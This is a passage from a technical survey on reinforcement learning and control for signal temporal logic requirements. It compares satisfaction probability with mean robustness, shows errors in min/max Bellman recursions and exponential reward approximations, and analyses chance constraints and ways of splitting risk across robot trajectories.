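Jones and colleagues acknowledge that p = 0 looks paradoxical for a learner whose objective is p. They explain that a probability maximiser is guaranteed to do at least as well on p only after infinitely many trials. The result therefore reflects 1,200 episodes of a particular training procedure, which explored little. The probability of choosing a random action was 0.9^t at iteration t. If an iteration is one episode, this falls below 1% after 44 episodes, leaving little time to find a rare success by chance.

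Aksaray and colleagues' learners may have stopped improving early too. Their published learning rate, the weight that Q-learning gives to new experience, is 0.95^k in episode k, which falls below 1% after 90 of the 2,000 episodes. The sum of these rates over all episodes is finite, but the convergence theorem they cite requires an infinite sum. With this schedule, the results of 0.732 and 0.936 mostly reflect learning in the first hundred or so episodes.

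In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the learning rate stays above 1% for about 4,500 episodes, and the advantage in satisfaction probability disappears. The two objectives give probabilities within one percentage point of each other on both tasks, which is within the sampling error of 1,000 test runs. We would expect this if partial credit mainly saves training time. Wang and colleagues also attribute the similar results to their exponential reward, which they say makes the two objectives numerically similar. Their learning curves for repeated visits still suggest that robustness can speed up training. On the other task, the robustness learner settled later because it was still searching for the centre of the target region after its runs were already as good as the other learner's.

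All three studies use grids of at most a few dozen cells or a coarse partition of the floor, and each compares one trained policy per objective. Hundreds of test runs measure that policy's satisfaction probability precisely, but they don't show how much a second training run would have differed. Jones and colleagues link being deep inside a region to safety from noise. This fits a task of staying inside the region better than it fits their printed formula, which makes the robot leave. Where that link exists, seeking a larger margin doesn't lower the satisfaction probability.

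If higher mean robustness does not come with a higher probability of satisfaction, more training can lower that probability. In the mud example, which exposed the gap in Jones and colleagues' proof, a learner with few episodes might happen to settle on the safer small region, but with enough episodes it would reliably choose the large one.

### Whether satisfaction probability can be learned at all

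For requirements with deadlines, p can be learned from experience, even though a learner trained on p can fail completely. The relevant standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. An objective is PAC-learnable if some algorithm finds, with any desired confidence, a policy within any desired distance of the best one, after a number of steps that does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities.

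Linear temporal logic (LTL) is an older logic related to STL, but without numerical margins or explicit time limits. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable exactly when its horizon is finite.

A small example shows why the deadline matters. A robot has to commit to one of two rooms and get through the door there. In one room the door opens with a tiny probability q at each push, and in the other it never opens. With no time limit, the right room gives p = 1 and the wrong room gives p = 0. But telling the rooms apart takes around 1/q practice pushes, so no fixed amount of practice is enough for every q. With a limit of 50 pushes, the right room gives at most 50q, so choosing the wrong room barely lowers p when q is too small to detect.

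An STL formula with only bounded time windows, checked at discrete steps on a finite grid, counts as a finite-horizon formula. The learner in Jones and colleagues' second task failed, but one that explored more systematically could therefore have found a good policy. The training such a learner needs grows with the number of states, so it is manageable with 676 τ-states but infeasible with 479 million.

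Requirements without a deadline need extra information. Alur and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, also prove that some LTL requirements have no PAC algorithm. They point to an earlier algorithm that works if the learner knows which transitions have non-zero probability. In the two-room example, that knowledge would reveal at once which door can open. Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, say that model-based methods with PAC guarantees are of limited use in deep reinforcement learning, where an accurate model of the transitions is often unavailable.

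Many learners for LTL maximise a substitute for p. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) explains that these substitutes have extra parameters, and that their optimal policy is guaranteed to be optimal for p only in a limit that no actual parameter value reaches. Alur and colleagues note that such algorithms still work well in practice, even with continuous states. An impossibility proof concerns the worst possible environment, and most environments are easier to learn in.

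### Longer tasks and neural networks

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of values with neural networks, which can handle continuous states and much longer episodes. On such tasks, one graded score for the whole run is often too little to learn from.

Meng, Chen and Fan (2025) give the clearest evidence in *TGPO*. Their method chooses a time for each subgoal in the formula and trains a policy to reach the subgoals on schedule. They tested it on ten STL tasks in each of five simulated environments. In the simplest environment, a point moving in a plane, they also removed parts of the reward to see which mattered.

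| Reward in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Robustness of the whole run only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and a penalty for entering forbidden regions | 46.9% |
| The same, with a bonus for each subgoal completed | 49.8% |
| Robustness, the penalty and the distance to the current subgoal | 84.6% |
| Full method | 89.0% |

These are averages over seven training runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 11 percentage points. The point moves exactly as commanded, so a policy that truly maximised robustness would satisfy the requirement from every start where this is possible. The 11.7% result therefore reflects a failure to learn and is not evidence against robustness as an objective. A single score after 100 steps ranks whole runs but doesn't show which of the 100 actions helped. The distance to the next subgoal changes at every step, and adding it to the reward made a larger difference than any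 other single term.

Memory mattered as much as reward. Removing the flags that record progress through the task lowered the success rate with the penalty and the distance from 84.6% to 47.5%. Removing the time as well lowered it to 11.4%.

Storing the last τ observations did well only in this simplest environment, with 84.1% against 87.5% for the full method. The full method reached 86.5% on a simulated drone and 61.6% on a four-legged robot, while most of the other methods stayed below 10%. The comparison favoured the other methods in one respect, since each had ten attempts from every start and only the run with the highest robustness counted.

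Krsmanović and Finkbeiner identify two cases where robustness stops reflecting partial progress, even when the learner receives it at every step. If a task has several parts, the minimum depends only on the weakest one. A robot that is still 2 m short of its goal does not raise ρ by keeping further from the wall. And once a robot has broken an "always" requirement, no later action can undo the violation, so changes in robustness no longer guide it.

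For tasks with parallel parts, the training reward adds a term for progress on every part. The total of this term over an episode depends only on the start state, so it helps the learner without changing which policy is best. The reward also subtracts a penalty at every step while a safety requirement is violated. This penalty does change the objective, because two runs with the same final robustness can now have different scores.

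Experiments by Bozkurt and colleagues complicate the idea that graded rewards beat yes-or-no rewards. Their method is designed to maximise p. It translates the STL formula into a timed automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the requirement the run has met and how much time is left for the others. The policy takes the machine's state as input, and the reward at every step depends on that state.

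The competing learners received the robustness at every step as a reward. For memory, they had either the last 5, 50 or 500 values of the signal or a recurrent network, which learns what to remember. All methods trained for 400,000 steps in five control environments, with five training runs each. One task required moving a signal above 3 and then below −3 while keeping it between −6 and 6. The robustness learners were competitive on this task in only one environment. A harder version also required the signal to return to the central range within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The robustness learners did substantially worse on this version, while both variants of the automaton method reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates.

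One of those variants, which uses only whether each predicate is true or false, beat learners with a fully graded reward. That comparison changes both the memory and the reward, so it can't show how much each contributed. The earlier comparison between the two automaton variants tests grading more cleanly, and their satisfaction rates were generally close. Once the reward marks each stage of progress, the size of the margin seems to add little to p.

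### Choosing a policy by its success rate

A designer who cares about p can still use a graded reward to get training started, save the policy at regular intervals, and pick the saved policy that succeeds most often in fresh test episodes. Meng and colleagues train on graded rewards and report success rates, but they choose the timing of the subgoals by the learner's estimate of future reward and keep the timings with the highest robustness for further training.

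Selecting by success rate takes many test episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, running about 8,400 episodes for each of 20 saved policies ensures, with 95% confidence, that every measured rate is within two percentage points of its true value. The policy with the highest measured rate then has a p at most four points below that of the best saved policy. Running this many episodes is practical in a fast simulator but rarely on a physical robot.

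Selection is also limited to the policies that training has produced. If every saved policy in the mud example heads for the large region, the best of them still fails 40% of the time.

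## When the learning rule optimises a different quantity

Choosing among saved policies can't correct a learning rule that optimises the wrong quantity. Q-learning maximises the expected sum of rewards, but robustness is a minimum or a maximum over time. Researchers have adapted Q-learning to robustness in two main ways. One replaces the sum in the update rule with a minimum or maximum. The other keeps the sum and turns the robustness at each step into an exponential reward. Both work, at least approximately, when the dynamics are deterministic, but under random dynamics both can favour a policy that has lower mean robustness and fails more often than an alternative.

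### The minimum of an average

In ordinary Q-learning, the value of a state is the reward there plus the average value of the next state. This works because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. For an "always" requirement, the obvious counterpart is

V(s) = min(h(s), E[V(s′)]),

where h(s) is the margin at the current state and s′ is the next state. But the average of a minimum is not the minimum of the averages.

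Suppose a robot's current margin is 0.5. Over the rest of the episode, its lowest margin will be 2 with probability 0.8 (the good case) or −1 with probability 0.2 (the bad case), which averages 1.4. The recursion returns min(0.5, 1.4) = 0.5. But over the whole episode, the lowest margin is 0.5 in the good case and −1 in the bad case, so the true mean is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The recursion's value is too high because the margin of 2 offsets the violation in the average, even though the current margin already limits the good case to 0.5.

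The error can change the robot's choice. If another action guarantees a lowest margin of 0.4 from now on, the recursion correctly values that action at 0.4 but ranks the first action higher. The robot then takes the first action and fails one time in five, although the other action would have given twice the mean robustness and no failures.

If c is the current margin and M is the lowest future margin, the recursion exceeds the true mean by the smaller of E[max(c − M, 0)] and E[max(M − c, 0)], which are 0.3 and 1.2 in the example. The recursion is exact only when M is always at least c or always at most c. Otherwise it overstates safety, sometimes badly. If M is 10 with probability 0.2 and −1 with probability 0.8, the recursion still returns 0.5, but the true mean is −0.7 and the robot fails in 80% of episodes.

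For "eventually", the matching rule takes the larger of the current margin and the average future value, which understates the expected maximum. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which an agent collects a reward of 6 and then chooses between a lottery that pays 12 or 0 with equal probability and one that pays 9 or 7 with equal probability. Counting the 6 already collected, the expected maximum is 9 for the first lottery and 8 for the second. The recursion returns 6 and 8, so it picks the second. If the requirement is to reach at least 7 at some point, this mistake happens to favour the policy that always succeeds over one that succeeds half the time.

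The recursion is exact when each step's score is only 0 or 1. If the robot is violating the requirement now, the chance of a violation during the episode is 1. If it isn't, the chance is the average of that chance over the possible next states. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove this and use the recursion to learn the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. The same rule can therefore be correct for satisfaction probability even though it is incorrect for mean robustness.

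### Where the recursion appears

Jones and colleagues' 2015 paper contains both a version of this recursion and a method that avoids most of the problem. Their equation for the optimal Q-function, written out for "eventually", takes the maximum separately for each possible next state and then averages. This handles the randomness of the next move correctly, but the value of the next state is already an average over everything after it.

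In the "always" version of the first example, the equation gives the correct 0.2 if the robot's next move determines whether M is 2 or −1. Now suppose the robot first moves to a state with a margin of 2 and only then either stays at 2 or drops to −1. The value of the intermediate state is 1.4, so the value of the first state is min(0.5, 1.4) = 0.5, although the mean robustness is still 0.2. The paper's proof that an update rule converges to the solution of this equation doesn't fix the error, because that solution is not the mean robustness.

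The algorithm in their experiments instead waits for an episode to end, then goes backwards through the recorded states and computes the actual maximum from each state onwards. Without discounting, averaging these maxima over episodes estimates the expected maximum for the policy that produced them. The recursion gap therefore doesn't explain the experimental results.

This update still doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing actions. In the lottery example, an agent that considers only future rewards compares 6 with 8 at the second step and picks the second lottery. It must account for the 6 it already has to identify the first as better. A τ-state, which holds the last τ observations, provides this information only while the step that earned the 6 is still among them.

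A similar recursion is central to reachability-based learning, which looks for the states from which a controller can stay safe indefinitely. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, adapted this branch of control theory to learning from experience. With g(s) as the safety margin, their equation for deterministic dynamics is

V(s) = (1 − γ)·g(s) + γ·min(g(s), max_a V(s′)),

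where γ is a discount factor and the maximum is over actions a. With deterministic dynamics, each action leads to a single next state, so there is nothing to average and no gap.

Ganai and colleagues say that an earlier method based on the graded safety value applies only to deterministic environments and policies, so they learn a probability instead. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) leaves stochastic dynamics to future work. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the goal under random dynamics as minimising the likelihood of entering a violating state, which is the 0/1 case.

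Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, put an average over next states inside the minimum. They interpret a non-negative value at a state, as γ approaches 1, to mean that the policy keeps an agent starting there safe. Suppose a state with margin 0.5 leads to a state with margin 2 with probability 0.8 and to one with margin −1 with probability 0.2, and the agent then stays in whichever state it reaches. The value of the first state is 0.5 for every γ, so it counts as safe, although one run in five ends in violation.

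Their model also includes an adversary that chooses the worst disturbance. If the adversary is the only source of uncertainty, the next state is fixed once it has acted, and the interpretation is correct. Their tests on simulated control tasks under adversarial disturbances produced near-zero violations, but the gap can only appear where the transitions are random.

The confusion between the recursion and the expected maximum predates these applications, and Veviurko and colleagues trace it to a 2006 paper by Quah and Quek that swapped the expectation and the maximum. *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines its value function as the expected maximum reward, but Veviurko and colleagues show that its recursion gives only a lower bound on that value when there is randomness.

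### Carrying the running minimum

The repair is to make the lowest margin so far, m, part of the state. The value then satisfies

V(s, m) = E[V(s′, min(m, h(s′)))],

and at the end of the episode it equals m. In the first example, m starts at 0.5. It stays there in the good case and falls to −1 in the bad case, so the average is 0.2, as it should be. For "eventually", the state carries the running maximum instead.

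Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues (2025), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs*, derive the same gap for a planner that minimises its expected worst single-step cost, and they correct it with a running maximum. They also found that once the planner has incurred a high cost, further steps up to that cost add no penalty, so it may circle forever without reaching its goal. They prevent this with a finite horizon, which an STL formula with bounded time windows already has.

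The learner can receive the change in m at every step as its reward. On the factory robot's run past the wall, the margins were 1.0, 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, so the rewards are −0.4, −0.3, 0 and 0. Adding them to the starting margin of 1.0 gives 0.3, the robustness of the wall requirement. Without discounting, this total always equals the final minimum, and an unmodified learning algorithm can maximise it. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the need to adapt the algorithm as a limitation of earlier methods for such objectives. Veviurko and colleagues adapted two standard deep learning algorithms, PPO and TD3, to a state with a running maximum, and the adapted versions outperformed the ordinary ones in a simulated maze.

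The policy needs little extra memory on a small grid. In the first task of Aksaray and colleagues, the robot moves among 36 cells with only six distinct margins. Since the running maximum is never below the current margin, there are at most 161 combinations of cell and running maximum. The policy must also track the time remaining. In continuous problems, the running value can range widely, so Chapman, Bonalli and colleagues (2021) avoid tracking it in *Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk*.

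For nested formulas, the learner must track more than one number. If "eventually" sits inside "always", it needs the recent past to evaluate the inner formula and the running minimum of that formula's robustness. When Meng and colleagues adapted the τ-state method for comparison, they instead stored the entire trajectory and gave the robustness as a single reward at the end. This makes the objective exactly E[ρ] but requires a very large input.

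### Turning a maximum into a sum

Aksaray and colleagues keep ordinary Q-learning by approximating the maximum with a formula called log-sum-exp:

max(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ (1/β)·log(e^(βx₁) + … + e^(βxₙ)) ≤ max(x₁, …, xₙ) + (log n)/β.

The largest number dominates the sum of exponentials when β is large. With β = 50 and the eight time points in their first task, the approximation is off by at most 0.042.

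They then drop the logarithm and the factor 1/β, which leaves a sum that Q-learning can maximise. For "eventually", the reward at each step is e^(βr), where r is the robustness of the inner formula at that step. For "always", it is −e^(−βr). According to their Theorem 4.2, the best policy for these rewards has a mean robustness within (log n)/β of the highest possible.

According to the proof, the policy that maximises E[g], where g is the sum of exponentials, also maximises E[log g] because the logarithm is strictly increasing. But applying an increasing function can change how policies rank by average, as tanh did for the landing controllers. The step is valid when each policy produces one fixed run and can fail when a policy's runs vary.

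A robot starts with r = −1 and makes one move towards a target, choosing between a cautious move and a gamble. The cautious move always reaches r = 0.9. The gamble reaches r = 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot at −1. With β = 50, the two objectives give these values.

| Quantity | Cautious move | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| E[(1/β)·log g] | 0.90 | −0.79 |
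| E[g] | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5.2 × 10²⁰ |

With the logarithm, the approximation is accurate and selects the cautious move. Without it, the gamble scores about 15 times as high as the cautious move, although it fails nine times in ten. The policy that maximises the reward loses 1.7 in mean robustness, but the theorem allows a loss of at most (log 2)/50, or 0.014.

Aksaray and colleagues recommend a large β to tighten the bound, but warn that it slows learning. In this example a larger β also makes the choice worse, because the learning rule switches from the cautious move to the gamble when β rises above about 23.

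Later papers repeat the step. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) also drops the logarithm on the grounds that it is increasing. Wang and colleagues then describe (1/β)·log E[g] − (log n)/β as a lower bound on mean robustness. For the gamble, this expression is 0.94, which is above the true mean of −0.8.

### Risk-seeking and risk-averse rewards

E[e^(βρ)] is a well-studied objective called exponential utility. Chapman and colleagues trace its use in Markov decision processes to Howard and Matheson in 1972. Maximising it is the same as maximising its certainty equivalent, (1/β)·log E[e^(βρ)], because the logarithm is applied after the averaging and doesn't change which controller is best. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed robustness that gives the same utility as the random robustness ρ. The version with a negative exponent, −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βρ)],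 is the negative of the entropic risk measure used in finance.

For small β, the two certainty equivalents are approximately

E[ρ] + (β/2)·Var(ρ) and E[ρ] − (β/2)·Var(ρ).

The "eventually" reward therefore favours variance, and the "always" reward penalises it. As β grows, the "eventually" reward approaches the best outcome a policy can produce and the "always" reward approaches the worst, however unlikely those outcomes are.

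The landing drone shows how much these quantities can differ. Its requirement concerns only the moment of touchdown, so "eventually within 1 m" and "always within 1 m" mean the same thing. With ρ in metres and β = 50, the three landing controllers score as follows.

| Objective | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean robustness | 0.700 | 0.296 | 0.269 | A |
| Certainty equivalent, "eventually" reward | 0.998 | 0.300 | 0.300 | A |
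| Certainty equivalent, "always" reward | −1.954 | −0.008 | −5.894 | B |

The learner ignores A's 3 m misses, which happen in a tenth of landings, if the designer writes the requirement with "eventually". If the designer uses "always" instead, A's score depends almost entirely on those misses, and the learner selects B. This choice also contradicts the theorem, because B's mean robustness is 0.404 below A's and the theorem permits no loss with a single time point.

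A smaller β brings the reward closer to risk neutrality, but it doesn't solve the problem because it also makes the log-sum-exp approximation less accurate. A scores higher under the "always" reward only when β is below about 0.63 per metre. At that value, the approximation over eight time points can be off by 3.3 m, which is more than the distance between A's best and worst landings.

The two kinds of reward are not equally dangerous. Chapman and colleagues use log-sum-exp to bound the worst constraint violation during a run. They keep the logarithm outside the average and claim only a one-sided bound. Applied to the mean, their result gives

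E[ρ] ≥ −(1/β)·log E[e^(−βr₁) + … + e^(−βrₙ)]

for an "always" requirement. Maximising the "always" reward thus raises a guaranteed floor under mean robustness, though the floor can be very low, such as −1.954 for A. For "eventually", the corresponding expression is a ceiling, and raising a ceiling guarantees nothing.

A designer may even want the caution of the "always" reward, since B fails far less often than A. But Chapman and colleagues mention that in linear systems with Gaussian noise, an extremely cautious setting can lead to a "neurotic breakdown" of the controller.

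In Aksaray and colleagues' first task, risk-seeking did no visible harm because the trained robot could reach the far corner of the target almost every time. The margin there is 1 higher than in the other target cells, so one step in the corner gives as much reward as e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, steps elsewhere in the target. A learner that maximised this reward exactly would head for the corner even if its chance of getting there were one in a billion.

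### Counting steps instead of runs

Aksaray and colleagues use the same construction for satisfaction probability, with a 0 or 1 in the exponent in place of r. For "eventually", a step that satisfies the inner formula then earns e^β, and any other step earns 1. If N of the n steps satisfy it, the total is

n + (e^β − 1)·N.

Only N depends on the policy, so the learner maximises the expected number of satisfying steps, although the requirement is met whenever N is at least 1. For "always", the same calculation shows that the learner minimises the expected number of violating steps, although the requirement is met only if there are none. These objectives can rank policies differently from p. The next table gives two choices, each over eight steps.

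| Requirement and policy | Expected count | p |
|---|---|---|
| "Eventually": stays in the target for 6 steps in half of runs, never reaches it in the rest | 3 satisfying steps | 0.5 |
| "Eventually": passes through the target for 1 step in every run | 1 satisfying step | 1 |
| "Always": violates for 1 step in every run | 1 violating step | 0 |
| "Always": violates for all 8 steps in a fifth of runs | 1.6 violating steps | 0.8 |

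The learner picks the first policy in each pair, which loses 0.5 in satisfaction probability in one pair and 0.8 in the other. The theorem allows a loss of at most 0.042. Changing β doesn't change the learner's choices, because it only shifts and rescales the total reward. Wang and colleagues' Proposition 2 states that, as β grows, the policy for this reward converges to the one that maximises the satisfaction probability. These examples show that the proposition can't hold in general.

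The robot's behaviour in their experiment is consistent with counting. It had to reach a goal region and stay there for two steps. It took the shortest path and remained there until the episode ended, although staying longer did not help satisfy the requirement. This was harmless because the fastest route was also reliable. *Deep reinforcement learning under signal temporal logic constraints using Lagrangian relaxation* (2022) uses the 0/1 exponent with neural networks, where the same algebra applies.

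For "always", the expected count does place limits on the probability. If V is the number of violating steps, then

P(V ≥ 1) ≤ E[V] ≤ n·P(V ≥ 1).

An expected count of 0.05 violations per run guarantees that at least 95% of runs satisfy the requirement. But a policy that fails in 5% of runs can have an expected count of up to 0.4 over eight steps, so a strict limit on the count may exclude policies that are reliable enough. The two objectives agree at zero, since the expected count is zero exactly when the probability of a violation is zero. Ganai and colleagues use the corresponding fact for discounted costs to define policies that are always safe. They object to the usual practice of allowing a small positive expected cost, because the designer has to tune the threshold by hand and some violations are still allowed.

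To maximise p itself, a learner can receive a reward of 1 at the first satisfying step and nothing afterwards, with a flag in the state to record success. The expected total without discounting is then p. For "always", the learner receives a penalty of 1 at the first violation only, which makes the expected undiscounted total p − 1. Both rewards are sparse, which is why satisfaction probability was hard to learn, so counting steps may still be useful early in training.

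## Requiring a satisfaction probability: chance constraints

Maximising the satisfaction probability p gives a designer no way to say how much reliability is enough. A chance constraint sets a minimum for p and lets the designer optimise something else above it, such as mean robustness, speed or energy use. With mean robustness as the objective, the problem is to

maximise E[ρ] subject to P(ρ ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

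The risk level δ is the share of runs allowed to fail. It often cannot be zero. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, will make some runs violate the specification whatever the controller does.

The constraint can also be written as a condition on a quantile. Let q be the δ-quantile of robustness, defined as the highest level x for which P(ρ ≥ x) ≥ 1 − δ. Since P(ρ ≥ x) never increases with x, P(ρ ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − δ exactly when q ≥ 0. "At least 95% of runs succeed" is therefore the same constraint as "the 5% quantile is not negative". The definition uses the highest level because several levels can fit the same quantile. Landing controller A has ρ = −2 in a tenth of its landings and ρ = 1 in the rest, so any level from −2 to 1 could serve as its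 10% quantile. Using the highest, 1, correctly shows that A meets a 0.90 minimum, while using a negative level would wrongly rule it out.

### A budget for failures

The three landing controllers show how the choice of minimum decides the result.

| Minimum p | Controllers allowed | Best mean robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | A, B, C | A, 0.700 |
| 0.95 | B, C | B, 0.296 |
| 0.995 | C | C, 0.2685 |
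| 0.999 | none | none |

Raising the minimum from 0.90 to 0.95 costs more than half of the mean. It also leaves something unused, because B fails only 1% of the time when 5% is allowed. A designer can use up the rest by choosing between A and B at random before each flight. If A flies with probability a, the constraint becomes

0.90a + 0.99(1 − a) ≥ 0.95,

which allows a up to 4/9. The mixture then fails exactly 5% of the time and has a mean robustness of 4/9 × 0.7 + 5/9 × 0.296, or 0.476. Mixing A with C instead gives 0.473.

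Eight in nine of the mixture's failures come from A and end 3 m from the centre of the pad. The 95% holds only before the draw, and once A is drawn, the landing fails one time in ten. If an operator draws once per drone instead of once per flight, four drones in nine will always use A and so stay below the required minimum probability.

The chance constraint permits failures up to a set probability, and an optimiser will use that allowance wherever failing improves the objective. The constraint does not account for how severe those failures are. Severity still has some influence if the objective is mean robustness, but none if it is flight time or battery use. A constraint on CVaR is stricter and takes severity into account.

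How much performance improves when some probability of failure is allowed depends on the task. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) minimise a cost while guaranteeing a minimum probability of reaching a goal and avoiding unsafe states. They divide the state space into cells and compute a small set of permitted control inputs for each cell. Any controller that stays within these sets has at least the guaranteed probability. While the system runs, a second algorithm looks for the permitted input with the lowest cost. Larger sets can allow a lower cost but reduce the guaranteed probability. They test the method on problems including the mountain car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley.

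| Size of the input sets | Guaranteed probability | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no choice) | 0.991 | 192.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.987 | 90.96 |
| 0.15 | 0.964 | 91.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.744 | 92.38 |

Lowering the guaranteed probability by 0.4 percentage points halved the cost, and lowering it by another 24 points did not reduce the cost further. The first row involves no cost optimisation, so much of the reduction probably comes from having any freedom to optimise. On a simulated car with steering noise, lowering the guarantee from 0.997 to 0.992 reduced the cost by only 2.3%. These probabilities are lower bounds for every controller within the sets, so the simulated runs may succeed more often.

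### One probability for the run or one for each moment

"Stay 1 m from the wall with probability 0.95" can mean two things. So far the constraint has applied to the whole formula, so 95% of runs must satisfy the formula from start to finish. A designer can also attach the probability to each predicate at each time, so that at any moment the robot is at least 1 m from the wall with probability 0.95.

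*Safe Control under Uncertainty* (Sadigh and Kapoor, 2015) introduces probabilistic signal temporal logic, which attaches probabilities to predicates. Sadigh and Kapoor model the uncertain quantities as Gaussian, and the requirement changes as the controller collects data and updates its beliefs about them. Chance-constrained temporal logic (Jha and colleagues, 2018) also attaches probabilities to predicates, as does *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* (2020), for teams of robots that are unsure where landmarks are and what they are. Attaching probabilities to predicates suits uncertain perception, where what matters is whether the robot is sure enough of something right now. Tumova and colleagues describe a related logic, Gaussian Distribution Temporal Logic, whose requirements apply directly to the robot's probability distribution over possible states.

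Neither kind of constraint implies the other. Suppose the factory robot must keep its distance from the wall at 20 checks, one per second, and passes each check with probability 0.95. If the same 5% of runs fail every check, 95% of runs satisfy the whole requirement. If the checks are independent, 36% do. If each run fails exactly one check, with all 20 equally likely, no run satisfies it.

For "eventually", the constraint on predicates can be the stricter one. A robot that touches its goal at second 3 in half its runs and at second 4 in the other half always satisfies "eventually reach the goal". But its probability of being at the goal never exceeds 0.5 at any single second.

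Some papers describe a constraint on individual predicates as if it were a constraint on the whole formula. *Control Design for Risk-Based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) presents a risk constraint on a formula as equivalent to a set of tightened predicates on the average trajectory. The same bound δ applies to the formula and to each predicate, so the equivalence depends on how the paper defines the risk of a formula. For "always", such a bound limits the risk each time the predicate is checked, but the share of runs that fail at least once can be much larger.

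### Dividing the risk between checks

A planner often needs constraints on individual predicates even if the designer cares about the whole run, because they are much easier to compute. Farahani and colleagues, for example, break a chance constraint on a formula into constraints on its predicates, which their controller can then handle as it replans at every step. The link between the two levels is the union bound. The probability that at least one check fails is at most the sum of the probabilities that each check fails:

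P(some check fails) ≤ P(check 1 fails) + … + P(check n fails).

The failure rate of the run is at most δ if each check meets its own risk level and these levels add up to δ. With 20 checks and δ = 0.05, an equal split gives each check a risk level of 0.0025.

Suppose the robot's distance to the wall at each check is Gaussian around its planned value. For a failure probability of 0.05 at one check, the planned distance must exceed the 1 m limit by 1.64 standard deviations. For 0.0025, it must exceed the limit by 2.81. If the standard deviation is 10 cm, the minimum planned distance rises from 1.16 m to 1.28 m.

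The required margin is much larger without the Gaussian assumption. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) requires each predicate to hold with probability 1 − η for every distribution that has the given mean and covariance. The necessary margin is √((1 − η)/η) standard deviations, which is Cantelli's inequality again, solved for the mean. This is 4.36 standard deviations for η = 0.05 and 19.97 for η = 0.0025. In the second case, the robot would have to plan to stay 3 m from the wall, and it may not have that much room.

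The union bound is exact if no run fails more than one check, and nearly exact if failures are rare and independent. With 20 independent checks that each have a 0.0025 probability of failure, 4.9% of runs fail, close to the bound of 5%. The bound is very conservative when failures occur together. If the robot's only error is an unknown sensor offset that stays constant during a run, it fails all 20 checks or none. The true failure rate is then 0.25%, and a margin of 1.64 standard deviations would have been enough to meet the 5% limit.

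Most physical errors build up and persist for a while, so they fall between these extremes. Renganathan's formula for Brownian motion gives an exact comparison. If the robot wanders randomly around a constant planned distance, that distance must exceed the 1 m limit by 1.96 standard deviations of the robot's final position for the robot to stay clear throughout the run with probability 0.95. The equal split requires 2.81 standard deviations at the last check, and with that clearance the robot fails in at most 0.5% of runs, a tenth of the 5% the designer allowed.

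Splitting the risk equally among the checks causes part of the excess clearance. At the early checks, the robot has hardly moved from its plan and needs almost none of the allowed risk. Giving each check only the risk it carries lowers the necessary clearance to about 2.31. The rest of the excess comes from runs that fail several checks in a row, because the union bound counts such a run once for every check it fails.

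More frequent checks make the equal split worse. With 1,000 checks over the same run, it requires a clearance of 3.89, though the true requirement never exceeds 1.96. In continuous time there are infinitely many moments to check, so each moment's share of the allowed violation probability is zero.

### Covering the whole run with one tube

Ma and colleagues avoid dividing the risk between predicates and checks. They plan a trajectory for the system without noise and add feedback that steers the real system back towards it. They then calculate a tube around the plan that contains the entire real trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. They shrink every region the robot must be in, and expand every region it must avoid, by the radius of the tube. If the plan satisfies the formula with these adjusted regions, every trajectory inside the tube satisfies the original formula. A run can then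 violate the formula only by leaving the tube, so adding predicates doesn't use up more of the risk budget.

The tube's radius grows only with the square root of log(1/δ), so cutting the permitted failure rate δ from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 widens the tube by at most 41%. On a linear test system, the tube was narrower than the margins from two earlier methods, both of which became more conservative as the time steps got shorter.

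They tested the method with δ = 0.001 on four simulated systems, with 10,000 runs each, and compared it with two other methods. One uses the same planner and feedback but leaves the regions at their original size. The other also uses the original regions but replans at every step from the current position.

| Method | Double integrator | Steered car | Planar aircraft | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
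| Original regions, one plan | 0.2% | 2.6% | 34.6% | 50.0% |
| Original regions, replanning | 21.8% | 22.4% | 9.0% | 77.6% |
| Regions adjusted by the tube | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The low rates are not very surprising, because all three planners minimise control effort, and with the original regions the lowest-effort plan often just touches the edge of a goal or an obstacle. Even a little noise there puts the robot on the wrong side about half the time. Replanning doesn't solve this, because each new plan may go to the edge again.

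The perfect scores also mean that the method failed far less often than the constraint allows. A failure rate of 0.001 would allow about 40 failures in 40,000 runs, and there were none, so the robot probably takes wider detours than it needs to. On hardware, a four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 trials.

### Training under the constraint

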